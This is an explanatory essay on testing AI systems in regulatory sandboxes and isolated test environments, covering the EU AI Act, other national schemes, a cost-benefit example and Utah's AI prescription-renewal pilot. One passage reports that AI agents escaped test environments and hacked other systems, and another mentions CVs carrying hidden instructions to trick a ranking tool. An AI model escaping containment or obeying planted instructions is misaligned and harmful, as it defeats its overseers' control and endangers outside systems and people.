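# The tradeoffs of testing AI systems in sandboxes before release

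## What an AI sandbox is and who runs one

An AI sandbox is a controlled setting in which people test an AI system for a limited time, under stated safeguards, before its wide release. Public authorities run some sandboxes to let firms try new products under supervision. AI developers run others on their own machines to see what a model does before it has access to real systems or data. Supporters expect sandboxes to speed up development and catch harm early. Critics think they weaken legal protection and favour the firms admitted to them, and doubt that a short test predicts much about later use.

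### The parts of a sandbox

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines regulatory sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time" (quoted in Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). The definition in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, adds a supervisor and a written plan. Under the Act, a public authority sets up the framework, and AI providers develop and test an innovative system inside it, sometimes in real-world conditions (definition reproduced in Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*).

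In a hypothetical case, a small firm has built a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. The EU classes such a tool as high-risk, so before selling it the firm must show in a conformity assessment that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements. The firm applies to a sandbox. The supervising authority is the public body that admits firms, watches the test and can stop it. Once the authority accepts the application, the firm becomes a participant. The job applicants whose CVs the tool reads are the test subjects.

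The firm and the authority then agree on a plan. Two employers will use the tool for six months. A recruiter will read every CV that the tool ranks near the bottom, and the firm will report rejections by sex and age to the authority each month. If the gap between groups passes a set limit, the test stops. At the exit stage, the firm releases the tool, redesigns it or gives it up, unless the authority has already ended the test.

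The European Commission's draft rules for AI Act sandboxes follow the same outline. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the rules admit only systems not yet on the market and require a plan that sets out objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards.

That outline leaves many choices open. Marcelin summarises work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who divide the process into pre-testing, testing and post-testing. Before the test, the authority has to decide who is eligible. During the test, the main choice is how realistic the conditions should be. Afterwards, the question is what a firm gets for taking part, such as a shorter conformity assessment.

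How realistic a test is makes a large difference to the people involved. If a CV-ranking tool is tested on stored CVs from vacancies that closed last year, nobody loses a job over a bad ranking. Someone could if the tool ranks live applicants, which is real-world testing. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a web page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes sandboxes as tests in conditions as close to real as possible, but it also lists a pilot project that only simulates a sandbox.

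### Legal relief, guidance and isolation

Some regulatory sandboxes give participants legal relief, meaning a temporary waiver of a rule or a promise not to enforce it. Suppose the law requires employers to send every rejected applicant a written explanation signed by a recruiter. The CV tool cannot work quickly under that rule. A sandbox with legal relief might suspend the signature requirement for six months, on condition that applicants still get the explanation and can ask for a human to review the decision.

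Other regulatory sandboxes give only guidance, and the firm must still follow the same rules as its competitors. The authority's staff go through the CV tool with the firm, explain how data protection or equality law applies to it, and follow the test. This gives the firm a clearer idea of what the law requires.

The EU's AI sandboxes fall between these types. Ahern says firms may stay away partly because the sandboxes cannot relax legal rules. They do offer a narrow form of legal relief, however. The Regulatory Review explains that participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, though they remain liable for damage to third parties. Even when only financial regulators ran sandboxes, people disagreed about how far they should relax rules. Ahern describes some traditional regulators as closed to the idea, others as open to tailor-made terms,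 and some as unclear about what they allow.

An isolated test environment is a computing environment, cut off from real systems and data, where a developer can run a model without its actions having any outside effect. It doesn't require a public authority. The CV firm might load its tool onto a server without an internet connection and feed it made-up CVs. If the tool can write to applicants, its messages go to a dummy mailbox. The firm can try reckless things, such as CVs with hidden instructions meant to trick the tool into ranking them highly, because no one's application depends on the result.

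A CV ranker is fairly easy to isolate. AI agents, which are models that run code and operate other software by themselves, are much harder to isolate, and developers have had failures. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* covered the regulatory aftermath in October 2026. In December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

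An isolated test environment cuts a model off from the outside world, while a regulatory sandbox with real-world testing lets the system reach a limited number of people for a limited time. A careful firm would use both, starting with the isolated environment. Because the two control different things, we can learn little about one from evidence that the other works.

Some publicly funded test sites are also called sandboxes. The EU has set up Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where firms can try AI products on real equipment. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* compares them to "operational sandboxes". There are four, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million in joint funding over five years, according to *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works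 on AI risk. The facilities supply machines and expertise. They can support a regulatory sandbox, but national authorities remain responsible for supervision.

### Pilots, beta releases, clinical trials and innovation offices

Several older arrangements resemble a regulatory sandbox. The CV tool would fare differently in each.

| Arrangement | What happens to the CV-screening tool | Who can end it |
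| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | One employer uses it in one department for a few months | The employer or the firm |
| Beta release | The firm puts an unfinished version online, and any employer who signs up can use it | The firm |
| Trial on the clinical model | Researchers assign vacancies at random to the tool or to a human recruiter, and compare the results | The researchers or an ethics committee, under a protocol written in advance |
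| Innovation office | The firm asks a regulator which laws apply and gets advice | There is no test to end |

A pilot can be as careful as any sandbox test, but it lacks a public body that has seen the plan and can stop the test. In a beta release, the firm usually doesn't select participants either, because it wants as many users as it can get.

Ahern traces the regulatory sandbox to Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled the idea on clinical trials in 2015. Regulators adopted only part of that model. A drug trial normally has a comparison group, the patients' consent and a measure of success that the researchers chose beforehand. A regulatory sandbox may have all of these, but the usual definitions don't require them. The CV tool could therefore leave a sandbox with both the firm and the authority satisfied, without anyone knowing whether a human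 recruiter would have picked better people.

Innovation offices cause the most confusion, because governments and surveys often classify them as sandboxes. Cullen International (2024) included the UK's AI and Digital Hub in a round-up of sandbox news. The hub was a joint service of several regulators that helped organisations check their AI products against different sets of rules, but it ran no live tests and waived no requirements.

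### From software to finance to AI

By the 1990s, programmers were using "sandbox" to mean a closed-off part of a computer where a program could run without harming the rest. Early web browsers ran Java programs from unknown websites this way. AI developers continue the practice when they test models in isolated environments.

The regulatory meaning dates from 2015, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, announced a sandbox for financial technology, or fintech, that opened in 2016. It addressed the problem of start-ups bringing digital products into a market whose rules were not written for such products. The authority let a selected group of start-ups test on a small scale and guided them through the rules as they went. It also wanted more competition, which, as Ahern points out, took a financial regulator well beyond its usual work as gatekeeper.

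Other regulators copied the scheme quickly. By 2020 the World Bank had counted fintech sandboxes in more than 50 countries. In 2024 Ahern knew of working ones in 19 of the 27 EU member states. Many had no statutory basis and some had no transparent operating rules, so their regulators had a lot of discretion. Sandboxes also appeared in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. Marcelin cites a 2022 study for the European Parliament that listed AI sandboxes in the UK and Norway.

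The Commission included AI sandboxes in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The purpose of a sandbox changed when the idea moved from finance to AI. Fintech sandboxes helped firms cope with old rules that fitted their products badly, whereas the AI Act's sandboxes, as Ahern observes, accompany a new law made for the products being tested. If the CV firm struggles with the AI Act, it is probably because the Act's broad requirements, on accuracy, human oversight or fundamental rights, leave it unsure what would satisfy them, rather than because legislators never imagined a CV-screening tool. An AI sandbox may also have to consider a wider range of harms, judging safety, discrimination and privacy in one test, while a financial regulator mostly has to consider customers' money and the stability of markets.

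### The EU's duty and its timetable

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A state can set up its own, share one with other states or join an existing one. Firms take part voluntarily, and start-ups and other small firms pay nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor may also open one for the EU's own institutions.

States had to prepare for the original deadline of 2 August 2026 without the Commission's detailed rules on how to set up and run a sandbox. The Commission published a draft only in December 2025, and the data protection supervisor was still commenting on it in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026).

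In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to extend the deadline by a year. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. States now have until 2 August 2027. Some reference pages, including the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI*, still give the 2026 date.

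The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for small and medium-sized firms, according to a European Parliament summary of the final text. Provisions on wider sandbox access and real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

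Counts of the sandboxes in operation are old. The Regulatory Review reported that one of 27 states had a sandbox at the time of the May 2026 agreement. Marcelin had given the same figure in April, citing Ahern, who collected her information in mid-2025. By that count, Spain had a working sandbox, five states were building one, four had said they would and 16 had announced nothing, which leaves one state unaccounted for. The number may well be higher by the end of 2026.

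The count also depends on what qualifies as a sandbox. The Future of Life Institute called Denmark's sandbox operational in May 2025, about a month before Ahern's cut-off. The discrepancy probably arises because the Danish data protection authority designed its sandbox to advise organisations that build or use AI on privacy law. That makes it a regulatory sandbox for AI, but it does not yet test compliance with the AI Act. Spain's sandbox does. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that December AESIA, the Spanish supervising authority, published guidelines for other firms based on the experience.

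### The Council recommendation of December 2026

Outside the AI Act and a few other laws, the EU has had no common approach to sandboxes. The Commission proposed one on 9 September 2026, as a Council recommendation. In its press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*, the Commission criticised fragmentation and uncertainty for innovators, and aimed the new framework at areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. According to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government briefing, the Commission prepared no impact assessment.

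The Council announced the member states' agreement on 4 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported its contents from the Council's statement. Sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. States should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, the participant's liability, confidential information and an exit strategy for bringing the product to market. They should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes, in which authorities agree beforehand how to divide responsibility, and calls for joint guidance on evaluating results.

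A Council recommendation is not legally binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, acknowledges that the proposal looks modest but sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal changes little for the CV tool, because the AI Act already provides for its sandbox. It could matter more to the maker of a delivery robot whose main obstacle is a national traffic rule.

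### The UK, Norway, Singapore and two US states

In Britain, several regulators run their own sandboxes that accept AI products. The Financial Conduct Authority takes AI products from financial firms, the Information Commissioner's Office has run a data protection sandbox since 2019, and the medicines regulator opened the AI Airlock in 2024 for medical devices that use AI. The CV firm would go to the Information Commissioner's Office. Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for AI projects since 2020, which offers guidance but no exemptions.

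Singapore's emphasis is technical. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a body it set up to promote AI testing, launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in 2025. The sandbox brings together firms that use AI applications and specialist testers. Work on the CV tool there would focus more on how to measure whether its rankings are reliable than on which law it might break.

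The two American schemes center on legal relief. A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax or suspend state rules for a participant. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a similar role to the state's Department of Information Resources and allows tests of up to 36 months. Neither state can waive federal law, so a tool for screening CVs that discriminated by race would still be illegal inside these sandboxes.

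Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes mapped 16 sandboxes relevant to AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026). They focus on people who build AI systems outside conventional firms, a group that generative AI has enlarged. They write that how easily these people can get into a sandbox is still poorly understood.

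## The argument for testing in a sandbox before release

### The control dilemma

The argument for sandboxes starts from a problem of timing. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Years later the harm is obvious, but by then firms have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and both will resist change. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his description of the late stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

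Car manufacturers sold millions of polluting vehicles before regulators made them clean up the exhaust, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Similarly, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that generative AI spread faster than governments could make policy for it, and that many of its risks came to light only once it was in wide use. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

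Supporters see a sandbox as a solution because it shows some of a product's effects before release. When two employers use the CV-ranking tool for six months, the authority can watch how recruiters treat the rankings and which applicants lose out, while the firm can still redesign the tool and few people depend on it.

Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to make choices they could reverse. He advised them to keep several technical options open, prefer systems that tolerate mistakes, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A sandbox fits that advice while it lasts, since two employers can drop a tool more easily than two thousand can. It does nothing to limit entrenchment after release unless the authority keeps the power to have the tool withdrawn.

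The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that authorities did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. According to the article, even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has a good safety record, because a few competent operators run plants with several layers of protection. Authorities have struggled more when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and hard to define.

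General-purpose AI looks like one of the hard cases. The CV tool is a mixed case. Discrimination is a familiar harm, and the firm can find much of it by running the tool on old CVs. It is harder to learn how much recruiters will defer to the tool's rankings before any recruiters have seen them.

### Five premises

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance in Hamburg, made the case for AI sandboxes in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023). He presented them as a third way between strict regulation and a free market. He argued that they would shorten the time to market, respond quickly to new technology, expose risks under controlled conditions, and let firms and regulators learn from each other. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which proposed its fintech scheme, had made similar claims.

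The case has five premises, which supporters seldom separate:

1. Harm during the test stays small.
2. The test shows how the system will behave after release.
3. Someone acts on the result.
4. The sandbox is a faster or surer route to market than the alternatives.
5. The regulator learns enough to improve the rules.

Harm should stay small because few people use the product and somebody checks what it does. In the FCA's example, a firm would offer automated investment advice to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any trade went through. The firm would learn how customers use the service and how its algorithm compares with a human adviser, but not what happens when customers act on bad advice that nobody has checked. Such safeguards make the test less like ordinary use, so the authority has to decide how much information to give up to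 protect people.

Ringe writes that controlled testing can identify and reduce risks. But to justify a release, a small test lasting a few months has to reveal the risks that matter, and some harms appear only at a larger scale. For example, a trial of a CV-screening tool with two employers would not show that an applicant it ranked badly might get no interviews anywhere if most employers in the region bought it.

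Someone also has to act on a bad result. The FCA thought it should keep the right to close a trial, but closing a trial does not by itself prevent a release. A firm has a reason to hold its product back if it expects to pay for the harm, but it may release the product anyway if it expects other people to bear it.

The premise about speed rests on the time firms lose when they can't tell what the law requires. The FCA's report, citing Ariel Dora Stern's 2014 study of medical technology, suggested that uncertainty about regulation can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. Those figures measure the problem in another industry, but not how much of it a sandbox would remove. Ringe goes further and treats the shorter time to market as proven. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), says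 the gain should matter most to start-ups and other small firms.

A sandbox also has to do better than other kinds of help. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), law professor Hilary Allen's critical review of ten years of fintech sandboxes, cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre. The report found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and that an innovation office might get similar results for less money.

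Supporters also argue that sandboxes help regulators learn. Ringe points out that the Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and that legislators would find it hard to revise. An authority can change the terms of a sandbox much faster. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, wants regulators to watch firms directly and adjust or repeal rules step by step. The OECD similarly expects sandboxes to help regulators refine requirements before applying them at scale. Nabil admits that many American schemes have struggled to attract a steady flow of applicants and to turn their findings into wider reform. Allen doubts that the law is as far behind as supporters think. She argues that regulators sometimes choose not to apply existing law to a technology until it is established, and that they could apply it sooner.

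Sandboxes make releases safer only if testing does little harm, the test is informative, and someone acts on the result. Whether they speed up development depends mainly on how they compare with other routes to market. Evidence that participants reach the market sooner or raise more money is therefore of little use in judging safety. Better rules could improve both safety and speed, but later and mostly for firms outside the sandbox.

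The early goals of regulatory sandboxes favoured firms. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists four intended benefits: quicker and perhaps cheaper launches, easier access to finance, more products tested, and suitable consumer safeguards. Allen observes that only the safeguards mainly address the public's needs.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose the CV tool has a 0.7 probability of being good, worth +100 to society, and a 0.3 probability of being harmful, worth −300. Nobody can tell beforehand which it is. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Releasing the tool at once has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, and withholding it has an expected value of 0. Without a test, the best choice is therefore to withhold the tool, even though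 it is probably good.

Adding a sandbox test costs 5 and delays release, which lowers the value of a good tool from 100 to 90. The test exposes 2% of the public to the tool. If harm is proportional to exposure, a harmful tool causes harm of 6 (2% of 300) during the test. The tool has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, so the expected harm during the test is 1.8.

| Choice | Working | Expected value |
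| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Release at once | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 | −20 |
| Sandbox that catches every harmful tool | 0.7 × 90 − 5 − 1.8 | 56.2 |
| Sandbox that catches 60% of harmful tools | 56.2 − 0.4 × 90 | 20.2 |
| Sandbox, but the firm releases whatever the result | 56.2 − 90 | −33.8 |

The 90 subtracted in the two bottom rows is the expected harm of a full release, 0.3 × 300. If the test misses 40% of harmful tools, society suffers 40% of that harm.

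If the test catches a share *d* of harmful tools, the sandbox is worth 56.2 − 90 × (1 − *d*), which is zero when *d* is about 0.38. If the test catches a smaller share, society would do better if the firm withheld the tool.

That assumes somebody would otherwise withhold the tool. If the firm would otherwise release it at once, testing only has to beat −20, and a test that catches just over 15% of harmful tools does so. Two people who agree on how good a test is can still disagree about the sandbox if one compares it with a cautious regulator and the other with an open market.

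The worst result comes when the firm ignores the test. The sandbox is then 13.8 worse than immediate release, because society spends 5 on the test, loses 7 on average from the delay to a good tool, and suffers an expected harm of 1.8 from the test itself. The quality of the test makes no difference in this case because nobody uses the results.

Harm may also grow faster than exposure. An AI agent that breaks into other computer systems might do all its damage during the test. The expected harm in the test would then be 90 instead of 1.8, and even a test that caught every harmful system would be worth 63 − 5 − 90 = −32. Such an agent should first be tested in an isolated environment.

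The table leaves out false alarms and long delays, either of which could make a real sandbox less valuable. If the test wrongly rejected one good tool in ten, the sandbox's value would fall by 6.3, and the version that catches 60% of harmful tools would be worth 13.9. If a long delay meant that a good tool was worth only 60 by the time it left the sandbox, the same test would be worth −0.8, slightly less than withholding the tool.

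A cheaper test might do almost as well. Suppose the firm runs the tool on stored CVs at a cost of 2, and the shorter delay leaves a good tool worth 95. This test catches only half of the harmful tools but exposes no one. It is worth 66.5 − 2 − 45 = 19.5, compared with 20.2 for the sandbox that catches 60%, so most of the sandbox's apparent benefit comes from testing at all.

Immediate release is better if the tool is very likely to be good. At a probability of 0.97, releasing at once is worth 97 − 9 = 88, while a sandbox that catches every harmful tool is worth 87.3 − 5 − 0.18 = 82.12. The sandbox prevents an expected harm of 9, but the test, delay and exposure together subtract almost 15. The two choices are worth the same at a probability of about 0.95.

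A sandbox that catches 60% of harmful tools is worth using over a narrower range, only when the probability that the tool is good is between about 0.61 and 0.92. Below that range the firm should withhold the tool, and above it the firm should release the tool without using the sandbox.

An authority should therefore turn away products that are almost certainly safe. The FCA's entry criteria are consistent with this, since they include whether the firm has a genuine need for the sandbox. But Collingridge's dilemma applies to admission too, because before the test, when the authority knows least about a product, it has to guess how likely the product is to be safe.

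### Whether innovation is a benefit

The example also assumes that a good tool is worth 100 to society, and supporters of sandboxes often take such gains for granted. The think tank CIPL (2025) calls innovation a key driver of economic progress that requires legal certainty. Genus and Stirling find the same assumption in EU policy, which in their view treats innovation as good regardless of its kind or the alternatives it shuts out. They criticize policymakers for counting the jobs an innovation creates without asking how many the same money would have created elsewhere. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) questions whether AI that systematically violates these rights should count as innovation.

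Allen objects that when regulators set out to promote innovation, the innovators benefit first, and everyone else has to hope that some of the benefit reaches them. She thinks many fintech firms offered little new technology beyond a pleasant app, and made their money by avoiding consumer protection rules that applied to their competitors. Some sold exploitative products to people whom banks had excluded. Most financial regulators have no explicit legal duty to promote innovation, though Ontario's securities regulator does. Others justify promoting innovation as a way to increase competition or efficiency, but Allen replies that those words mean different things to a participating firm, its industry and the public.

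In early 2025 she argued that generative AI was too unreliable to have many business uses, but the models have improved a great deal since, so that part of her case is dated. Two of her other points don't depend on how capable the models are. One is her point about who benefits. The other, which she takes from the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, is that the case for loosening rules is stronger in closed industries with little innovation, and AI has plenty of innovators and investors.

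The objection changes the result in the example. Suppose 80 of the 100 is profit that the CV firm takes from its rivals, so society gains only 20. If delay again reduces the value by a tenth, a sandbox that catches every harmful tool is worth 0.7 × 18 − 5 − 1.8 = 5.8. The sandbox would have to catch about 94% of harmful tools, rather than 38%, to be better than withholding the tool.

Supporters can reply that a sandbox can require innovation to benefit consumers, rather than treating it as good in itself. The FCA justified its scheme as a way to promote competition in the interests of consumers. A product had to offer a good prospect of identifiable benefit to consumers, both at entry and throughout the test. The test also lets the authority check whether the promised benefit is real, which it could not do by reading the firm's application.

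This is a good reply to the charge that sandboxes must put innovation first, but it depends on whose benefit the authority counts. The CV firm's customers are employers, so a tool that saves them time would pass a test of customer benefit even though it could harm applicants, who never chose it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many. A six-month test is likely to show the time recruiters save sooner than the damage to the careers of people who never got an interview. An authority that wants to weigh both has to decide before the test how it will look for the harm.

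Allen prefers what Michael Hsu, then acting head of a US banking regulator, called taming, in which regulators make a new technology conform to existing standards even if that slows it down. Hsu contrasted this with accommodation, which Allen says rests on a false belief that every innovation benefits the public. A sandbox that offers only guidance is fairly close to taming because it leaves the law unchanged. Her objection is stronger against schemes that grant legal relief, and she considers such relief integral to most sandboxes.

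Ringe wanted sandboxes to offer more relief from rules. Like Ahern, he doubted that a sandbox without the power to relax rules would attract many firms, and he compared the draft AI Act's sandbox to a marketing trick. If he is right, sandboxes that don't relax rules, which best answer Allen's objection, will also have the most trouble finding participants.

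## AI prescription renewals in Utah: one sandbox from application to results

Utah's AI sandbox offers the kind of legal relief that Ringe thought firms would want. Its best-known participant is Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. State law reserves that task for licensed practitioners, but Utah agreed not to enforce the rule for a year. Doctors would check every renewal at first and only a small sample later.

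### The application

Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. Its application is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, is the signed contract. The company argued that renewals take up doctors' time even though many are routine, and that patients who can't get one promptly may stop taking their medicine. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

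The company's main evidence was its own study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is weak evidence about renewals, where a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the question is whether anything has changed since. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that company scientists wrote the paper and that nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman, who teaches medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He thought officials were mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith".

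### The agreement

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The system went live in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

As legal relief, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that a licensed clinician remains responsible for their care and that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". Those statements are hard to reconcile with the promise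 about named prescribers.

Privacy law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two agencies that arise from its work in the pilot. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Every month it reports how many renewals the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report any complaint, and any harm it learns that a renewal has caused. If a patient falls ill months later and never contacts the company, the state may not hear about it.

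### How a renewal works

The application sets out the process in five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, dose and instructions, and checks that the name matches the patient's.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
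4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal fits them, it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If the case is complicated or raises a safety concern, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.

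Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, although news reports often give 190 or 191. The list included vitamin E and melatonin as well as blood thinners, so the potential harm from a wrong renewal varied widely.

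### From full review to sampling

In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

In phase one, a human can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone, as in the FCA's example of automated investment advice. In phase two, the patient may already have taken the pills by the time the doctor finds the mistake, and in phase three, no doctor will routinely look at 90–95% of renewals.

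The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach. The office later tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to its FAQ, each group of medicines now advances separately, after pharmacies fill 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move. If the groups correspond to the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them could advance. The change also means that easy blood-pressure renewals no longer count toward moving blood thinners into phase two.

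However, the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A group could therefore reach 250 prescriptions with far fewer than 250 patients.

### The first five months

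In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months, all in phase one. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The last column of this table therefore applies the percentages to 250 hypothetical cases.

| Result | Reported share | Out of 250 cases |
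| --- | --- | --- |
| System recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 164 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 175 |
| System escalated the case to a doctor | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Doctor agreed that escalation was appropriate | 69% of escalations | 48 |

Counting renewals and escalations together, the first doctor agreed with about 85% of the system's decisions.

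The 91% figure estimates how often the system does what a single doctor would do with the same file. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a lab result. Without prior review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. This is the more useful figure for deciding whether the system can work unsupervised.

The 97% figure comes from the data sheet, whose wording Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces. It is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors accepted. This is a reasonable test of whether a decision falls within normal medical practice, but it is easier to meet than approval by the first doctor alone. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the 164 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned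 some of them.

Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between the two figures to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That is partly right, since second doctors approved about two-thirds of the renewals that first doctors had disputed. But if the first doctors' objections had been arbitrary, second doctors should have approved about 91% of those renewals, the same rate as for others. The disputed cases were probably harder. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't establish this, which would require two doctors to review the same random sample of cases.

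Both figures also depend on the information the system collected. If a patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay and the system's questions don't reveal it, both doctors can wrongly approve the renewal. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement rates alone do not show the tool is safe to use independently.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A high agreement rate helps their company reach phase two, where it needs less of their time per renewal. The company could also gain from their judgment that 31% of escalations were overcautious, since co-founder Adam Oskowitz said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the five-month results will apply to an older, more cautious version. This doesn't mean the doctors judged dishonestly, and they did hold back 9% of renewals, but outsiders can't tell how much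 their employment affected the results. Doctors with no stake in the company could settle this by reviewing the same files without knowing what the system had recommended. The state has started an independent review.

There is little other evidence from the early months. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its system and its doctors, and rated the risks from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages. It had postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, so nobody could yet say whether the pilot was keeping patients on their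 medicine, as Doctronic had proposed.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked officials to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. Doctronic had promised in its application to share test results with the board. The board also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires someone to check the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

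The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also noted that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

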